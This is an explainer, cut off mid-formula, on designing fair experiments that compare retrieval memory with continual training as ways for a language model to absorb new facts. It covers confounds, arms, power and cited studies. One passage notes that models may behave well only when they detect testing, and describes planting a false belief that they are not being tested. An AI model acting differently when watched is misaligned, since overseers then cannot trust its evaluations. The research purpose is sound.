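# How to compare retrieval memory and continual training fairly as ways for a language model to integrate new beliefs

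## Two places to keep a new belief, and why they are hard to compare

A language model gets its general knowledge from its initial training, which sets the values of several billion numbers called weights or parameters. The weights then stay fixed, so developers have to add later information, such as an election result or a user's change of address, separately. They have two main ways to do this.

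With retrieval memory, software stores new information as text outside the model, searches that text for each question, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. With continual training, a developer trains the information into the model's parameters, and the model answers without that text in the prompt. Researchers have compared the two for years, mostly by counting correct answers to single questions. That count does not show whether the model also updates its other answers that depend on the new fact.

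Suppose a user named Maya told her assistant last year that she lives in Boston. This spring she asks it how to pack a lamp for the apartment she has just rented in Denver. In the following weeks she asks when to call her sister in Boston to reach her at 8 p.m., how to get to her new office without a car, and which state's income tax to set money aside for. These later questions don't mention the move, but the assistant has to take it into account to answer that she should call at 6 p.m. her time, take a Denver bus, and save for Colorado tax. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 test scenarios of this kind. In one of them, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for an apartment in Portland, but never says outright that she has left Seattle.

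### Storing, searching and prompting

Simple retrieval systems save the conversation in chunks, and others use a language model to extract short statements such as "Maya lives in Denver". An embedding model then turns each entry into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too. The software ranks the entries by the dot product of their vectors with the question's vector and copies the top K (often five) in front of the question. The language model answers from this combined text, with no change to its weights.

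A store also needs upkeep. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory methods, includes merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and removing outdated entries in the life cycle of such a memory. Maya's old Boston entry should be removed at this stage, but often it isn't.

Errors add up across the steps of retrieval memory. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) lists three: extraction misses facts that the user only implied, indexing strips an entry of its context, and search returns the wrong fragment. Maya's tax question has little in common with a remark about a lamp, so a similarity search may well miss that remark, even though it is the one sentence that matters.

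Even when a memory system retrieves the right sentence, the model may still answer wrongly. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the strongest of the five existing memory systems they tried. For requests of the type "suggest a commute plan for this week", the new evidence appeared among its top 20 search results in 67.8% of cases, and 78.6% of the answers in those cases still failed. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model and an old one by 2026, so some of the failures may be due to the model rather than the memory store. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model that read the histories directly without search, got only 55.2% right across all question types.

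### Training the fact in

The simplest way to store a new belief in the weights is continued pretraining, which continues the model's original training on new text. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After enough passes over "Maya lives in Denver", the model tends to continue "Maya lives in" with "Denver". Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt and a desired answer, such as "Where does Maya live?" and "Denver", and usually adjusts the weights only for errors in predicting the answer.

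Either method can change all the weights or only a small added set. The common small set is a LoRA adapter, which leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, which makes 131,072 numbers to train, under 1% of the original. A developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or permanently merge it by adding BA to W. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) took twenty invented facts in turn, training a new adapter on each and merging it into the model before starting the next.

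Distillation trains a model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, and here the teacher is usually the same model with the evidence in its prompt. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, set it up as follows. The model reads a context C and writes questions that someone might later ask because of it. It answers each question q with C still in view. A student copy then gets q without C, and training shrinks the gap between the two sets of next-token probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly:

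KL( p_teacher(next token | C, q, answer so far) ‖ p_student(next token | q, answer so far) )

When the teacher has "Maya lives in Denver" in its prompt and is asked the tax question, it gives "Colorado" a high probability. Training makes the student more likely to give that answer too, even though the student never sees the sentence about Denver. Distillation can therefore teach a fact's consequences as well as the fact itself, provided that the practice questions call for them. O'Neill and colleagues tried an off-policy variant, in which the teacher writes all the answers before training starts, and an on-policy variant, in which the student writes a new answer at every training step and the teacher provides its own next-token probabilities at each position in that answer.

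None of this helps if the model cannot use the fact even when it is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore first measure a "context gap", the score with the context in the prompt minus the score without it. O'Neill and colleagues report the two scores separately. Under lenient grading that accepts any answer containing the fact, the untouched model scores 4% without the fact in the prompt and 91% with it. These scores are the floor and ceiling for a method that stores the fact in the weights.

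The routes also differ in how easily an operator can update them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that writing to a store is quick, and an operator can revise or delete a single record. Writing to weights takes optimisation, and afterwards the fact has no single location, so it is hard to delete or trace to its source. Beliefs can be lost in both routes. Later training can overwrite what earlier training put into the weights, whereas an entry in a store remains intact but stops being retrieved as newer entries outrank it.

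### What it would mean for a system to believe that Maya moved

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) takes its notion of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He argued that we may as well call a raccoon's internal state a belief, because the ordinary logic of belief predicts what the raccoon will do. For a language model, this suggests testing whether it gives the same answer when the wording changes, whether it accepts that a viper has a brain if it accepts that a viper is a vertebrate, and whether changing one belief leaves unrelated ones alone.

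As a working definition, a belief is what a system is disposed to say and act on across contexts. The system includes the store as well as the model, so Maya's assistant can believe that she lives in Denver even if that fact is in a database and not in the weights. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. Neither definition settles whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

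Belief integration is the degree to which a system uses a newly learned fact in all the answers it bears on, including those that follow from it only by inference. Consistency across contexts is a weaker property, which requires only that a system's answers to related questions can all be true together, whatever the wording or task. An assistant that still places Maya in Boston on every question after she has moved to Denver is consistent but has not integrated the new fact. If it says she lives in Denver but calculates her taxes for Massachusetts, it can repeat the new fact, but it has not integrated it and its answers are inconsistent.

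Someone building an assistant has to decide whether coherent answers are worth losing the ability to delete beliefs easily. The comparison also matters to safety researchers, because a model that notices it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. One remedy that Sutradhar and Roger describe is to make the model believe something false during the test, such as that it is not being tested. This works only if the belief affects the model's decisions and not just its answers to questions about the belief.

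The way each method works does not settle which is better. Hase and colleagues note that adding information to the input leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot influence the model's outputs on other inputs where the information would matter. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that a search can overlook experience that is only indirectly relevant. This seems right about Maya's taxes, but a model does not automatically use a fact in its weights wherever it is relevant either. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) treats learning a fact and learning to retrieve it as separate achievements, and cites earlier work in which models used a trained fact under some prompts and not under others.

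### Retrieval's early win

The best-known direct comparison, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023), tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama2, Mistral and Orca2) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first set covered five subjects from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions: anatomy, astronomy, college biology, college chemistry and prehistory. The second had 910 new questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. The paper compared continued pretraining on text from Wikipedia, for at most five passes, with retrieval that put up to five chunks of the same text into the prompt.

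On the exam subjects, retrieval with the untouched model beat training alone in 28 of 30 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama2 in astronomy and in chemistry, both without worked examples in the prompt. On current events the gap was far larger. These are the shares of correct answers, where guessing would give 0.25:

| Model | Untouched | With retrieval | Trained on the text | Trained on text and paraphrases |
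|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.481 | 0.875 | 0.504 | 0.588 |
| Llama2 7B | 0.353 | 0.585 | 0.219 | 0.392 |
| Orca2 7B | 0.456 | 0.876 | 0.511 | 0.566 |

Llama2 did worse after training on the plain text than it did without that training. Paraphrases helped every model, and accuracy rose with each increase in their number. Ovadia and colleagues therefore hypothesized that new knowledge "must be repeated in numerous ways" for a trained model to learn it. They presented the work at the EMNLP conference in November 2024, and *InstructReplay* (2026) cites it for the claim that retrieval outperforms unsupervised fine-tuning.

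The result is solid evidence about that kind of training on those models, but much weaker evidence about the two routes in general. GPT-4 wrote the current-events questions from the same chunks that the search would later look through, so each question had a matching passage. Ovadia and colleagues give this one-to-one match as a reason for retrieval's strong results. Each retrieval score on the exam subjects is also the best across five values of K, the number of chunks retrieved. On prehistory without worked examples, Llama2 scored 0.481 with one chunk and 0.429 with five, which is below the untouched model's 0.448. The comparison also left out supervised fine-tuning, as they acknowledge, and did not equalise the resources used by the two routes.

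The largest omission for the question of belief is in the scoring. Ovadia and colleagues write that a model which knows a fact can answer questions about it accurately and consistently, but their formula counts only correct answers. They did not pair questions whose answers might contradict each other.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, came closer to a fair comparison. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either as training data or in the prompt (for the largest sets, a sample of them). One data set described fictional celebrities, giving the name before the description. When the test gave the description and asked for the name, the trained model scored near zero and the model with the documents in its prompt scored near the maximum. The researchers then had a model write out inferences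 from the documents and added these to the training data. The gap closed, and on a richer data set the trained model often did better. This is good evidence that much of the original gap came from the training data. It is little evidence about retrieval in practice, though, because the documents were put in the prompt without a search.

Later comparisons have mixed results. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of an embodied agent whose main comparisons were fixed in advance, retrieval beat distillation of the same memory by 23 percentage points. In *Route to Remember* (2026), weight memory did better on recent sessions, and retrieval did better beyond about twenty sessions. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the model answered 97% of questions with a keyword search over clean single sentences, but 74% when the search ran over longer chunks. Writing the facts into the model's weights scored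 82% with the smaller of two models, so how the text was split made more difference there than the choice between retrieval and weights.

A confound is a difference between two conditions, other than the one under study, that could produce the result by itself. Four confounds recur in these comparisons, and a test of belief integration has to remove them all.

Retrieval and continual training often use different information. The training set may include answers and inferences that a helper model wrote from the source text, while the retrieval store holds only the source text. The trained model has then been trained on conclusions that the retrieving model must infer.

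The two methods also differ in how many examples of a fact they use. A retrieval store needs only one copy of a sentence, while O'Neill and colleagues trained on as many as 24 examples of each fact. Varied wording helps training, so continual training on one phrasing of a fact is a weaker baseline than training on two dozen.

The two methods are also hard to compare because training does most of its computation in advance, while retrieval adds computation to every question. In *In-Cell Learning*, the trained model answered from a prompt of 75 tokens, while the retrieval arms used 90 to 827. These counts leave out both the computation used for training and the effort that went into tuning each method.

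Finally, a measure can be biased towards one route by its design. A question that the model can answer by repeating a stored sentence favours retrieval. Sutradhar and Roger have good reasons for scoring an answer as a failure if it names the prompt as its source, but a retrieval system that cites its passages would fail that test every time.

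## Choosing the question, the experimental arms and the sample size

Before removing these confounds, a designer has to choose between two questions, because each needs a different experiment.

The storage question is whether a new fact governs more of a model's answers when it is in the weights or in the prompt, given the same information, model and instructions. The designer has to equalise things that no developer would bother to equalise. The designer may even give the retrieval arm the right passages without a search, because a failed search is a fault of the search engine, not an effect of reading a fact from a prompt.

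The system question is which complete system works better for a given budget. Search errors count in this comparison because anyone who builds the system will have to deal with them. Each side may use any technique its developers know, as long as it stays within the budget.

The two answers can differ. Continual training might produce more coherent beliefs than retrieval in a matched test and still be the worse choice for an assistant whose user changes plans every week, because weights are slow to update.

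Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, studied a question close to the system question. They compared 11 memory methods using the same histories, prompts and helper model. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, a graph of entities and their relations scored 0.683 on questions about long dialogues, and a trained adapter scored 0.399. On planning tasks in a simulated household, the adapter did better, completing 29.9% of tasks compared with 23.1% for the graph and 22.4% for the model without memory. This reversal is only suggestive, because the adapter and the graph differed by nine tasks out of 134. The dialogue scores are useful to someone choosing a memory method for a chat assistant, but they don't show that weights are a bad place to store dialogue facts, because a better training recipe might have raised the adapter's score.

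### An invented experiment and its seven arms

The examples from here on come from a small hypothetical experiment. Its designer writes 200 facts about made-up places, people and companies, so that the facts can't have appeared in any model's initial training. One fact is that the ferry to Orrin Island leaves only from the port of Calder. The model being tested has 8 billion parameters.

For each fact, the designer writes five pairs of probes, which are test questions that are kept out of training and whose answers depend on the fact. One pair is "Which port does the Orrin ferry leave from?" and "Can a tourist in the town of Weyburn board the Orrin ferry without leaving town?" A system that answers "Calder" and "yes" has contradicted itself, because Calder is not in Weyburn. The main measure is the contradiction rate, the share of pairs on which a system's two answers cannot both be true.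 With 200 facts there are 1,000 pairs.

An arm is one of the conditions that an experiment compares. This experiment has seven:

| Arm | Weights | Prompt, besides the question |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Untouched | An empty space for passages |
| Oracle evidence | Untouched | The correct passages, supplied by the experimenter |
| Retrieval as deployed | Untouched | Whatever the search returns |
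| Trained weights | Trained on the facts | An empty space for passages |
| Trained weights with retrieval | The same trained weights | Whatever the search returns |
| Unrelated training | Trained on other text | An empty space for passages |
| Irrelevant passages | Untouched | Wrong passages of equal length |

Leaving the slot for retrieved entries empty in the arm without memory keeps the wording of the prompt template the same in every arm. Huang and colleagues did this when they tested how many entries to retrieve. Any gain over the model without memory must then come from the entries, not the template.

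Extra text can change a model's answers even when it is useless. In the household tasks, two simple search methods did worse than no memory once they retrieved more entries. Huang and colleagues also measured how a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, spread its attention while answering questions about dialogues. As the model received more retrieved entries, their share of its attention rose from 5% to 66%, and the share on the rest of the task's context fell from 34% to 10%. The irrelevant-passages arm measures this side effect. Subtracting its score from the score of retrieval as deployed leaves the effect of the passages' content. The designer can draw the irrelevant passages from the same store, after checking that none of them contains the answer.

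Training also has side effects. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model the format of the answers along with the facts, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If the model in the example trains on short questions and answers, it may do better on short questions on any topic.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, dealt with the same problem when measuring how harmful medical advice in the training data changes a model's behaviour. The main reference was a copy of the model trained with the same settings on correct answers to the same 6,000 questions. Even correct advice may have had an effect: Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of harmful requests before this training and 79% after, although with only 35 requests the difference is within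 the noise. In the invented experiment, the unrelated-training arm trains on an equally large set of other invented facts, in the same formats and for the same number of steps. The difference in results between this arm and the trained weights is the effect of learning these 200 facts.

The difference in performance between oracle evidence and retrieval as deployed measures how much is lost in the search. In *MedKIT* (2026), a test of how models integrate new medical knowledge, much of retrieval's shortfall came from search difficulty. Comparing the two conditions can also help with the separate task of diagnosing individual wrong answers.

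The arm with both training and retrieval shows what a store adds to weights that have already trained on the facts. Together with three other arms it also shows whether the two routes overlap:

interaction = (trained weights with retrieval − trained weights) − (retrieval as deployed − no evidence)

On a score where higher is better, a value of zero means the gains from retrieval and training add together. A negative value means retrieval helps less after training, perhaps because the weights already supply the same facts or only because scores are already near the maximum. A positive value suggests that training made the model better at using retrieved passages.

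The designer compares trained weights with retrieval as deployed to answer the system question, and with oracle evidence to answer the storage question. The cleanest version of the second comparison gives the oracle passages to the model from the unrelated-training arm, because both models have then had the same amount of training and differ mainly in where the 200 facts are.

### Scoring between the floor and the ceiling

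Raw scores are hard to compare across models and sets of questions, because some questions are easy to guess and others are hard even with the text in view. The no-evidence arm gives the floor and the oracle-evidence arm gives the ceiling. A normalised score places any other arm between them:

normalised score = (arm − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

O'Neill and colleagues measured a floor of 4% and a ceiling of 91%. A method that scored 60% on the same test would get (60 − 4) / (91 − 4) = 0.64, so it would have closed about two thirds of the gap. The score can be negative, as it would be for Llama2 trained on the plain text in Ovadia and colleagues' current-events test.

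Trained weights can also score above 1, because this ceiling is only the untouched model's score with the right text in its prompt. *MedKIT* gave the correct evidence to both Llama 3.1 and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1, and used the gap between their scores to estimate how many failures came from using the evidence badly. Training can improve that use and teach the expected answer format, and the training set may also contain inferences that are already worked out. A long prompt may also distract the untouched model, and in some experiments distilled weights have scored higher than the full context.

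The designer should therefore leave scores above 1 as they are and look for the reason. Giving the oracle passages to the model from the unrelated-training arm provides a second ceiling. If trained weights score above the first ceiling but not the second, the excess probably comes from format or general practice. If they score above both, the training text may have contained something that the passages lacked.

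Accuracy fits this formula, but the contradiction rate doesn't. An untouched model that wrongly places the Orrin ferry in Weyburn on both probes doesn't contradict itself, so the model that sets the floor for accuracy may have close to the best possible contradiction rate. The designer should report the raw contradiction rate next to accuracy.

### A pre-registered test with a robot arm

*Externalise the Memory*, by Cheng-Yin Tu of the Nikon Research Corporation of America, used several of these experimental arms. Tu pre-registered the study, writing down the hypotheses and tests before seeing the results. In a simulator, a robot arm has to bring its hand within 5 cm of a cube. In each of up to 40 rounds, a vision-language model (Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters) looks at the scene and picks a target position, and control software moves the robot arm towards it.

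A teacher version of the model also has a memory, where it writes down a lesson after each attempt. At the start of a new attempt, software retrieves lessons from similar situations and puts them in the prompt, each with the first camera image of the attempt it came from.

Tu trained four adapters for the same model on the teacher's recorded rounds. All four used the same 2,791 rounds, of which 992 were good examples and 1,799 bad ones, and the same settings. They differed only in the text that the model learned to write along with each action. Tu either included or left out the teacher's reasoning, and either included or left out the gist of the retrieved lessons, which makes a 2×2 design. Each combination then had 100 attempts without retrieval. Tu also attached a frozen copy of the teacher's memory to each adapter, and to the model with no adapter. These are the successes out of 100:

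| Text learned along with the action | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning | 15 | 49 |
| Gist of lessons | 19 | 55 |
| Gist of lessons and reasoning | 26 | 53 |
| No adapter | 22 | 48 |

The 22 comes from a separate run with different starting positions. All the results with retrieval except the 49 come from a follow-up in October 2026. Tu registered the follow-up after the first results but before its runs.

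The main hypothesis was that memory would carry over into the weights, so the adapter trained on lessons and reasoning would beat the one trained on actions alone by at least 10 points. It won by 1 point, 26 to 25, with a 95% confidence interval from −11 to +13. But the test was too weak to show whether the hypothesis was true. With 100 attempts per arm and the strict significance threshold that Tu had registered, the observed gap had to be at least 14.2 points to be significant. The test had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points. Tu rightly withdrew the claim that memory had moved into the weights without claiming the opposite.

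The pre-registered test of the two routes compared the adapter trained on lessons and reasoning, without retrieval, with the reasoning adapter plus retrieval. Retrieval led by 23 points (interval 9.6 to 35.3), with 49 successes to 26. The lead is solid, but the two sides used different adapters.

A comparison on identical weights avoids this. With the reasoning adapter on both sides, switching retrieval on raised successes from 15 to 49, or 34 points. Tu labels this result exploratory because it was not among the main tests named in advance, but at z = 5.15 it is very unlikely to be chance. It doesn't fully answer the storage question, because the training text for those weights left out the lessons. Those weights were also the weakest of the four without retrieval, which makes the gain look larger. The follow-up on the adapter trained on lessons and reasoning is more informative. Retrieval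 raised its successes from 26 to 53, so even weights trained on the lessons gained 27 points from having them in the prompt.

Tu predicted that, with retrieval, the model without an adapter would do worse than the trained one. The model without an adapter scored 48 and the trained one scored 49. The interval for the difference runs from −14.6 to +12.6, so the adapter may have helped or hurt somewhat, but the experiment detected no benefit.

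The first move of each attempt suggests a reason. All four adapters shifted the first target by about the same amount whatever the situation, as if they had learned the teacher's average correction. With retrieval, the corrections varied more between attempts. Tu concludes that this kind of training moves the average correction into the weights and loses the part that depends on the situation. This analysis is also exploratory, and a larger adapter or more data might have kept more of that part.

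The result was weaker on a second, harder task with two robot arms, only one of which Tu scored. Retrieval on identical weights raised successes from 14 to 20, with an interval of −4.5 to +16.4 for the increase. The store also held fewer past attempts, 100 instead of 547. Tu had calculated beforehand that a 1-point effect of memory in weights would be undetectable at this sample size, and left that test out of the second task.

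Normalised scores make the second result look better than it is. After seeing the results, Tu set the floor at the adapter's score without retrieval and the ceiling at the teacher's score with its memory. Retrieval closed about 99% of the gap between them on the first task (34.0 of 34.3 points) and 42.9% on the second (6 of 14). But the second task's interval, normalised the same way, runs from −32% to +117%, even if the 14-point gap is exact. Dividing by a small gap magnifies noise, so normalised scores need their own error bars.

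The study is limited as evidence about belief integration. It tests a motor skill, so it doesn't show how a model would treat a new fact, and no two of its measurements could contradict each other. The two routes also used different information. The weights were trained on a text summary of the lessons, while the prompt held the lessons and their images, and Tu did not separate the effects of text and image. The study is still good evidence that, with this training recipe, this robot did better with its memory in the prompt.

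### How many facts, and how many probes on each

A rough formula gives the number of independent observations that each arm needs:

n per arm ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the base rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

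Tu's memory-in-weights test had a base rate of about 25% and a registered minimum difference of 10 percentage points. Even at the ordinary significance threshold, the formula gives 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.01 = 300 attempts per arm, but Tu ran 100.

Suppose that answers in the invented experiment contradict each other on 30% of pairs. Detecting a 10-point difference requires 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.01 = 336 pairs per arm, and detecting a 5-point difference requires 1,344. The experiment has 1,000 pairs, which at first sight is only a little short of the number needed to detect a 5-point difference.

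But the 1,000 pairs are not independent. If training failed to fix the ferry's port in the weights, all five pairs about the ferry are likely to go wrong together. The design effect measures how much such clustering costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pairs per fact and ρ is the correlation between results on the same fact. With five pairs and an invented correlation of 0.4, it is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. The 1,000 pairs are then worth 1,000 / 2.6, or about 385 independent ones. That is enough for a 10-point difference and far too few for a 5-point one.

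A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clustering. The clustered error was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a set of maths questions that each appear in several languages, and about three times as large on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text. Under the formula, these ratios correspond to correlations of roughly 0.3 and 0.5.

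Writing more probes about the same facts barely helps. Ten pairs per fact would make 2,000 pairs, but their effective number would rise only from 385 to about 435. At this correlation, 200 facts can never give the equivalent of more than 200 / 0.4 = 500 independent pairs, however many pairs are written for each fact. Adding facts helps more, and about 700 facts with five pairs each would be enough to detect a 5-point difference.

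### Tests, repeats and a plan fixed in advance

All arms answer the same probes, so the analysis should compare them probe by probe. Some facts are easier than others for every system, and pairing the results removes this shared difficulty from the noise. If both arms' results vary equally and correlate at r, pairing multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r. Miller puts the reduction at a third in an example with a correlation of 0.5, but the formula in the same paper gives a half. Even a half would only reduce the 1,344 to 672, still well above 385.

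McNemar's test is the standard paired test for results that are either right or wrong. It uses only the cases where the two arms differ. On Tu's second task, retrieval turned nine failures into successes and three successes into failures. If retrieval made no difference, each of those twelve changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least this uneven would then occur 14.6% of the time, so the result could easily be chance.

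This test treats every case as independent, so with five pairs per fact it would overstate the precision of the result. Resampling by fact solves this problem. The designer draws 200 facts at random, with replacement, from the original 200, includes all the pairs for each drawn fact, and computes the difference between the arms. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. Kaplan used this method on a test with 30 basic questions in six wordings each, treating them as 30 independent units, not 180. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes clustered standard errors and sample sizes.

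Language models often answer the same question differently on a second try, which adds noise to their scores. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces this noise. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, Miller calculates that two answers per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to get steadier answers, because this changes the system under test and can make results vary more from question to question.

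Kaplan also checked the measurement by having each model answer every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. In one set of 40 comparisons, the 95% interval wrongly showed a difference in two, as expected by chance. The invented experiment should include the same check on at least one arm. If two sets of answers from an unchanged model differ in far more than 5% of comparisons, the error bars are too narrow.

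The weight route also needs repeated training runs. Training starts from a random state and takes the examples in a random order, so two adapters trained on the same data can hold different facts. Adding probes can't reveal this variation, because it only measures one adapter more precisely. Kaplan retrained some models with a different random seed, the number that sets these random choices, and got similar falls of 12.1 and 12.4 points. A designer can't assume such agreement for 200 new facts. Without any variation between training runs, the invented experiment can detect a difference as small as about 9.3 points. If runs differed by a standard deviation of 3 points (also invented), the smallest detectable difference would be about 12.5 points with a single run and about 10.5 with the average of three.

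Before training anything, the designer should fix a plan that names the main comparison and measure, the smallest difference that would matter, the number of facts and training runs, the statistical test, and the rules for dropping faulty probes. Tu's study shows why the plan should include the test. In one comparison, the paired test gave a p-value of 0.046 and the unpaired test 0.054, so a researcher free to choose between them could have reported the one below 0.05. Tu had set a stricter threshold of 0.02 in advance, so neither result was significant. Although the study was pre-registered, its sample was too small for its main hypothesis, which is why the power calculation has to come before the plan is final.

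Seven arms allow 21 possible comparisons, and if all the arms were equal, about one would look significant by chance at the 5% threshold. *evalci* applies Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it for each one after that. Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. Even with only two main comparisons, the first threshold is 2.5%, which raises the sample size needed to detect a 10-point difference from 336 to about 400, just above the 385 available. The invented experiment is therefore large enough for only one main comparison, and the rest should be labelled exploratory.

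The plan should also define what would count as a tie. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound for this, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If the two routes in the invented experiment had the same contradiction rate, an unpaired analysis could put the true difference within about 5.4 points either way. Showing that the routes are equal to within 2 points would require a much larger set of facts.

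## Giving both routes the same information

The first confound to remove is the difference in information between the two routes. A trained model may contradict itself less often simply because the helper model that expanded its training text wrote consistent answers into it.

A content audit can find such differences before the experiment starts. The designer breaks the evidence for each fact into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, and lists what follows from them. The designer then checks which of these statements each route receives. Here is an invented audit of four texts about the Orrin ferry:

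| Claim | Original text | Extracted note | Question-answer pairs | Synthetic article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry leaves from Calder | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| It leaves from no other port | Stated | Missing | Missing | Stated |
| Calder lies outside Weyburn | Stated | Missing | Missing | Stated |
| A tourist in Weyburn must leave town to board | Follows | Doesn't follow | Stated | Stated |
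| The ferry carries cars | Missing | Missing | Missing | Added by the generator |

The extracted note reads "Orrin ferry: port of Calder". If the retrieval route searches such notes while the weight route trains on the question-answer pairs, the trained model has seen the answer to the probe about the tourist in Weyburn, but the retrieving model has no way to work it out. Their contradiction rates would differ even if where a fact is stored had no effect.

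A designer can easily forget to include the claim that Calder lies outside Weyburn. An inference from a new fact usually needs a second premise. In the example of Maya's taxes, that premise is that Denver is in Colorado, which the model learned in its initial training. The model learned nothing there about invented towns, so the designer has to include the second premise in the evidence for both routes.

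With 200 facts, a language model can do most of the listing and checking while a person rereads a sample. The audit records only which claims each route receives, so the experimenter needs to control separately how often each claim appears and in how many wordings.

### What each kind of text keeps and adds

Raw transcripts keep the most information, including hints such as Maya's remark about packing a lamp, but the hints are hard to find among the small talk. Extracted notes are easier to search, but whoever writes them has to decide what matters before anyone has asked a question. If one route gets transcripts and the other gets notes, the first has an advantage unrelated to how it stores information.

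Question-answer pairs restate the facts in the format of the test and often state conclusions. Synthetic documents, such as made-up news reports about a fact, can connect it to other facts and put it in new contexts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a generator turns a small source corpus into a larger synthetic one and the model trains on the synthetic corpus instead of the source. Because the generator may make up false facts, the paper discusses methods that keep the source documents in the generator's prompt. This should reduce false additions, but the generator can still add true facts, which matter just as much for a fair comparison.

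*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) trains on generated question-answer pairs and generated documents. Its retrieval baseline uses the model from before this training. A search fetches 128 document chunks, and a second model picks the best eight. This is a strong baseline for the system question, but to answer the storage question, the search would have to cover the generated text too.

### When the generator knows more than the documents

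The generator is often a stronger model than the one under test, and it may leak knowledge of the subject from its own training. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, using 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 with four questions about each, 468 in total. The model was Llama-2-7B, whose training data ends in September 2022. They tested it without the articles to set a floor, and with the right article in the prompt to set a ceiling.

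Accuracy came very close to the ceiling when a keyword search supplied the single best-matching article, but fell well below the ceiling when the search supplied five chunks instead. Training on the plain articles helped only modestly, but accuracy rose as the researchers added rewritten versions. With four kinds of rewriting (simple, clear, terse, and question-answer), the trained model did about as well as whole-article retrieval. Without the question-answer versions, it only approached the accuracy of chunk retrieval.

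GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and, in the main comparison, the training text. Some training questions may therefore resemble test questions, although Abonizio and colleagues checked that none were identical. When they removed the question-answer form from the training text, accuracy dropped a lot with GPT-4o as the generator and less with Llama-2-7B. They offer indirect contamination from similar questions as a possible explanation. The pattern fits, but GPT-4o may also write more useful questions, or its own training data may have covered these events. Having a third model write the test questions would help tell these explanations apart.

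The leak is probably larger in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. Multi-hop questions require the model to combine several pieces of information. The researchers cut Wikipedia's descriptions of events in 2024 into chunks of 200 tokens, and GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions about every chunk, for a total of more than 10,000. These are the shares of correct answers, where guessing would give 0.25:

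| Condition | Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.276 | 0.278 | 0.326 |
| With retrieval | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.753 |
| Trained on the text | 0.320 | 0.329 | 0.392 |
| Trained on questions | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.884 |

In the last row, the models trained on questions scored 13 to 16 points higher than the retrieving models, but the two groups did not have the same information. The trained models learned from DeepSeek's questions and were tested on GPT-4's questions about the same short chunks. A 200-token chunk contains a limited number of facts to ask about, so many test questions probably closely resembled training questions. The retrieving models saw none of DeepSeek's questions. The models trained on questions also picked their answers through an added classification layer, while the others were scored on the probability of the letters A to D.

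The comparison between retrieval and training on the text comes closer to equal content, since both used the Wikipedia descriptions. Retrieval scored 33 to 36 points higher. However, the test still favoured retrieval because each question came from a single chunk, so one good passage could contain everything the model had to combine. A search would have more difficulty with a belief that depends on two distant documents.

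### Crossing the text with the route

The designer can separate the effect of the added text from the effect of storage by running each route on both the original and the expanded text. Let R be the score with retrieval and W the score with trained weights, where higher is better, and let the subscripts O and E stand for original and expanded text. Many published comparisons report W_E − R_O, which splits into two parts:

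W_E − R_O = (W_E − R_E) + (R_E − R_O)

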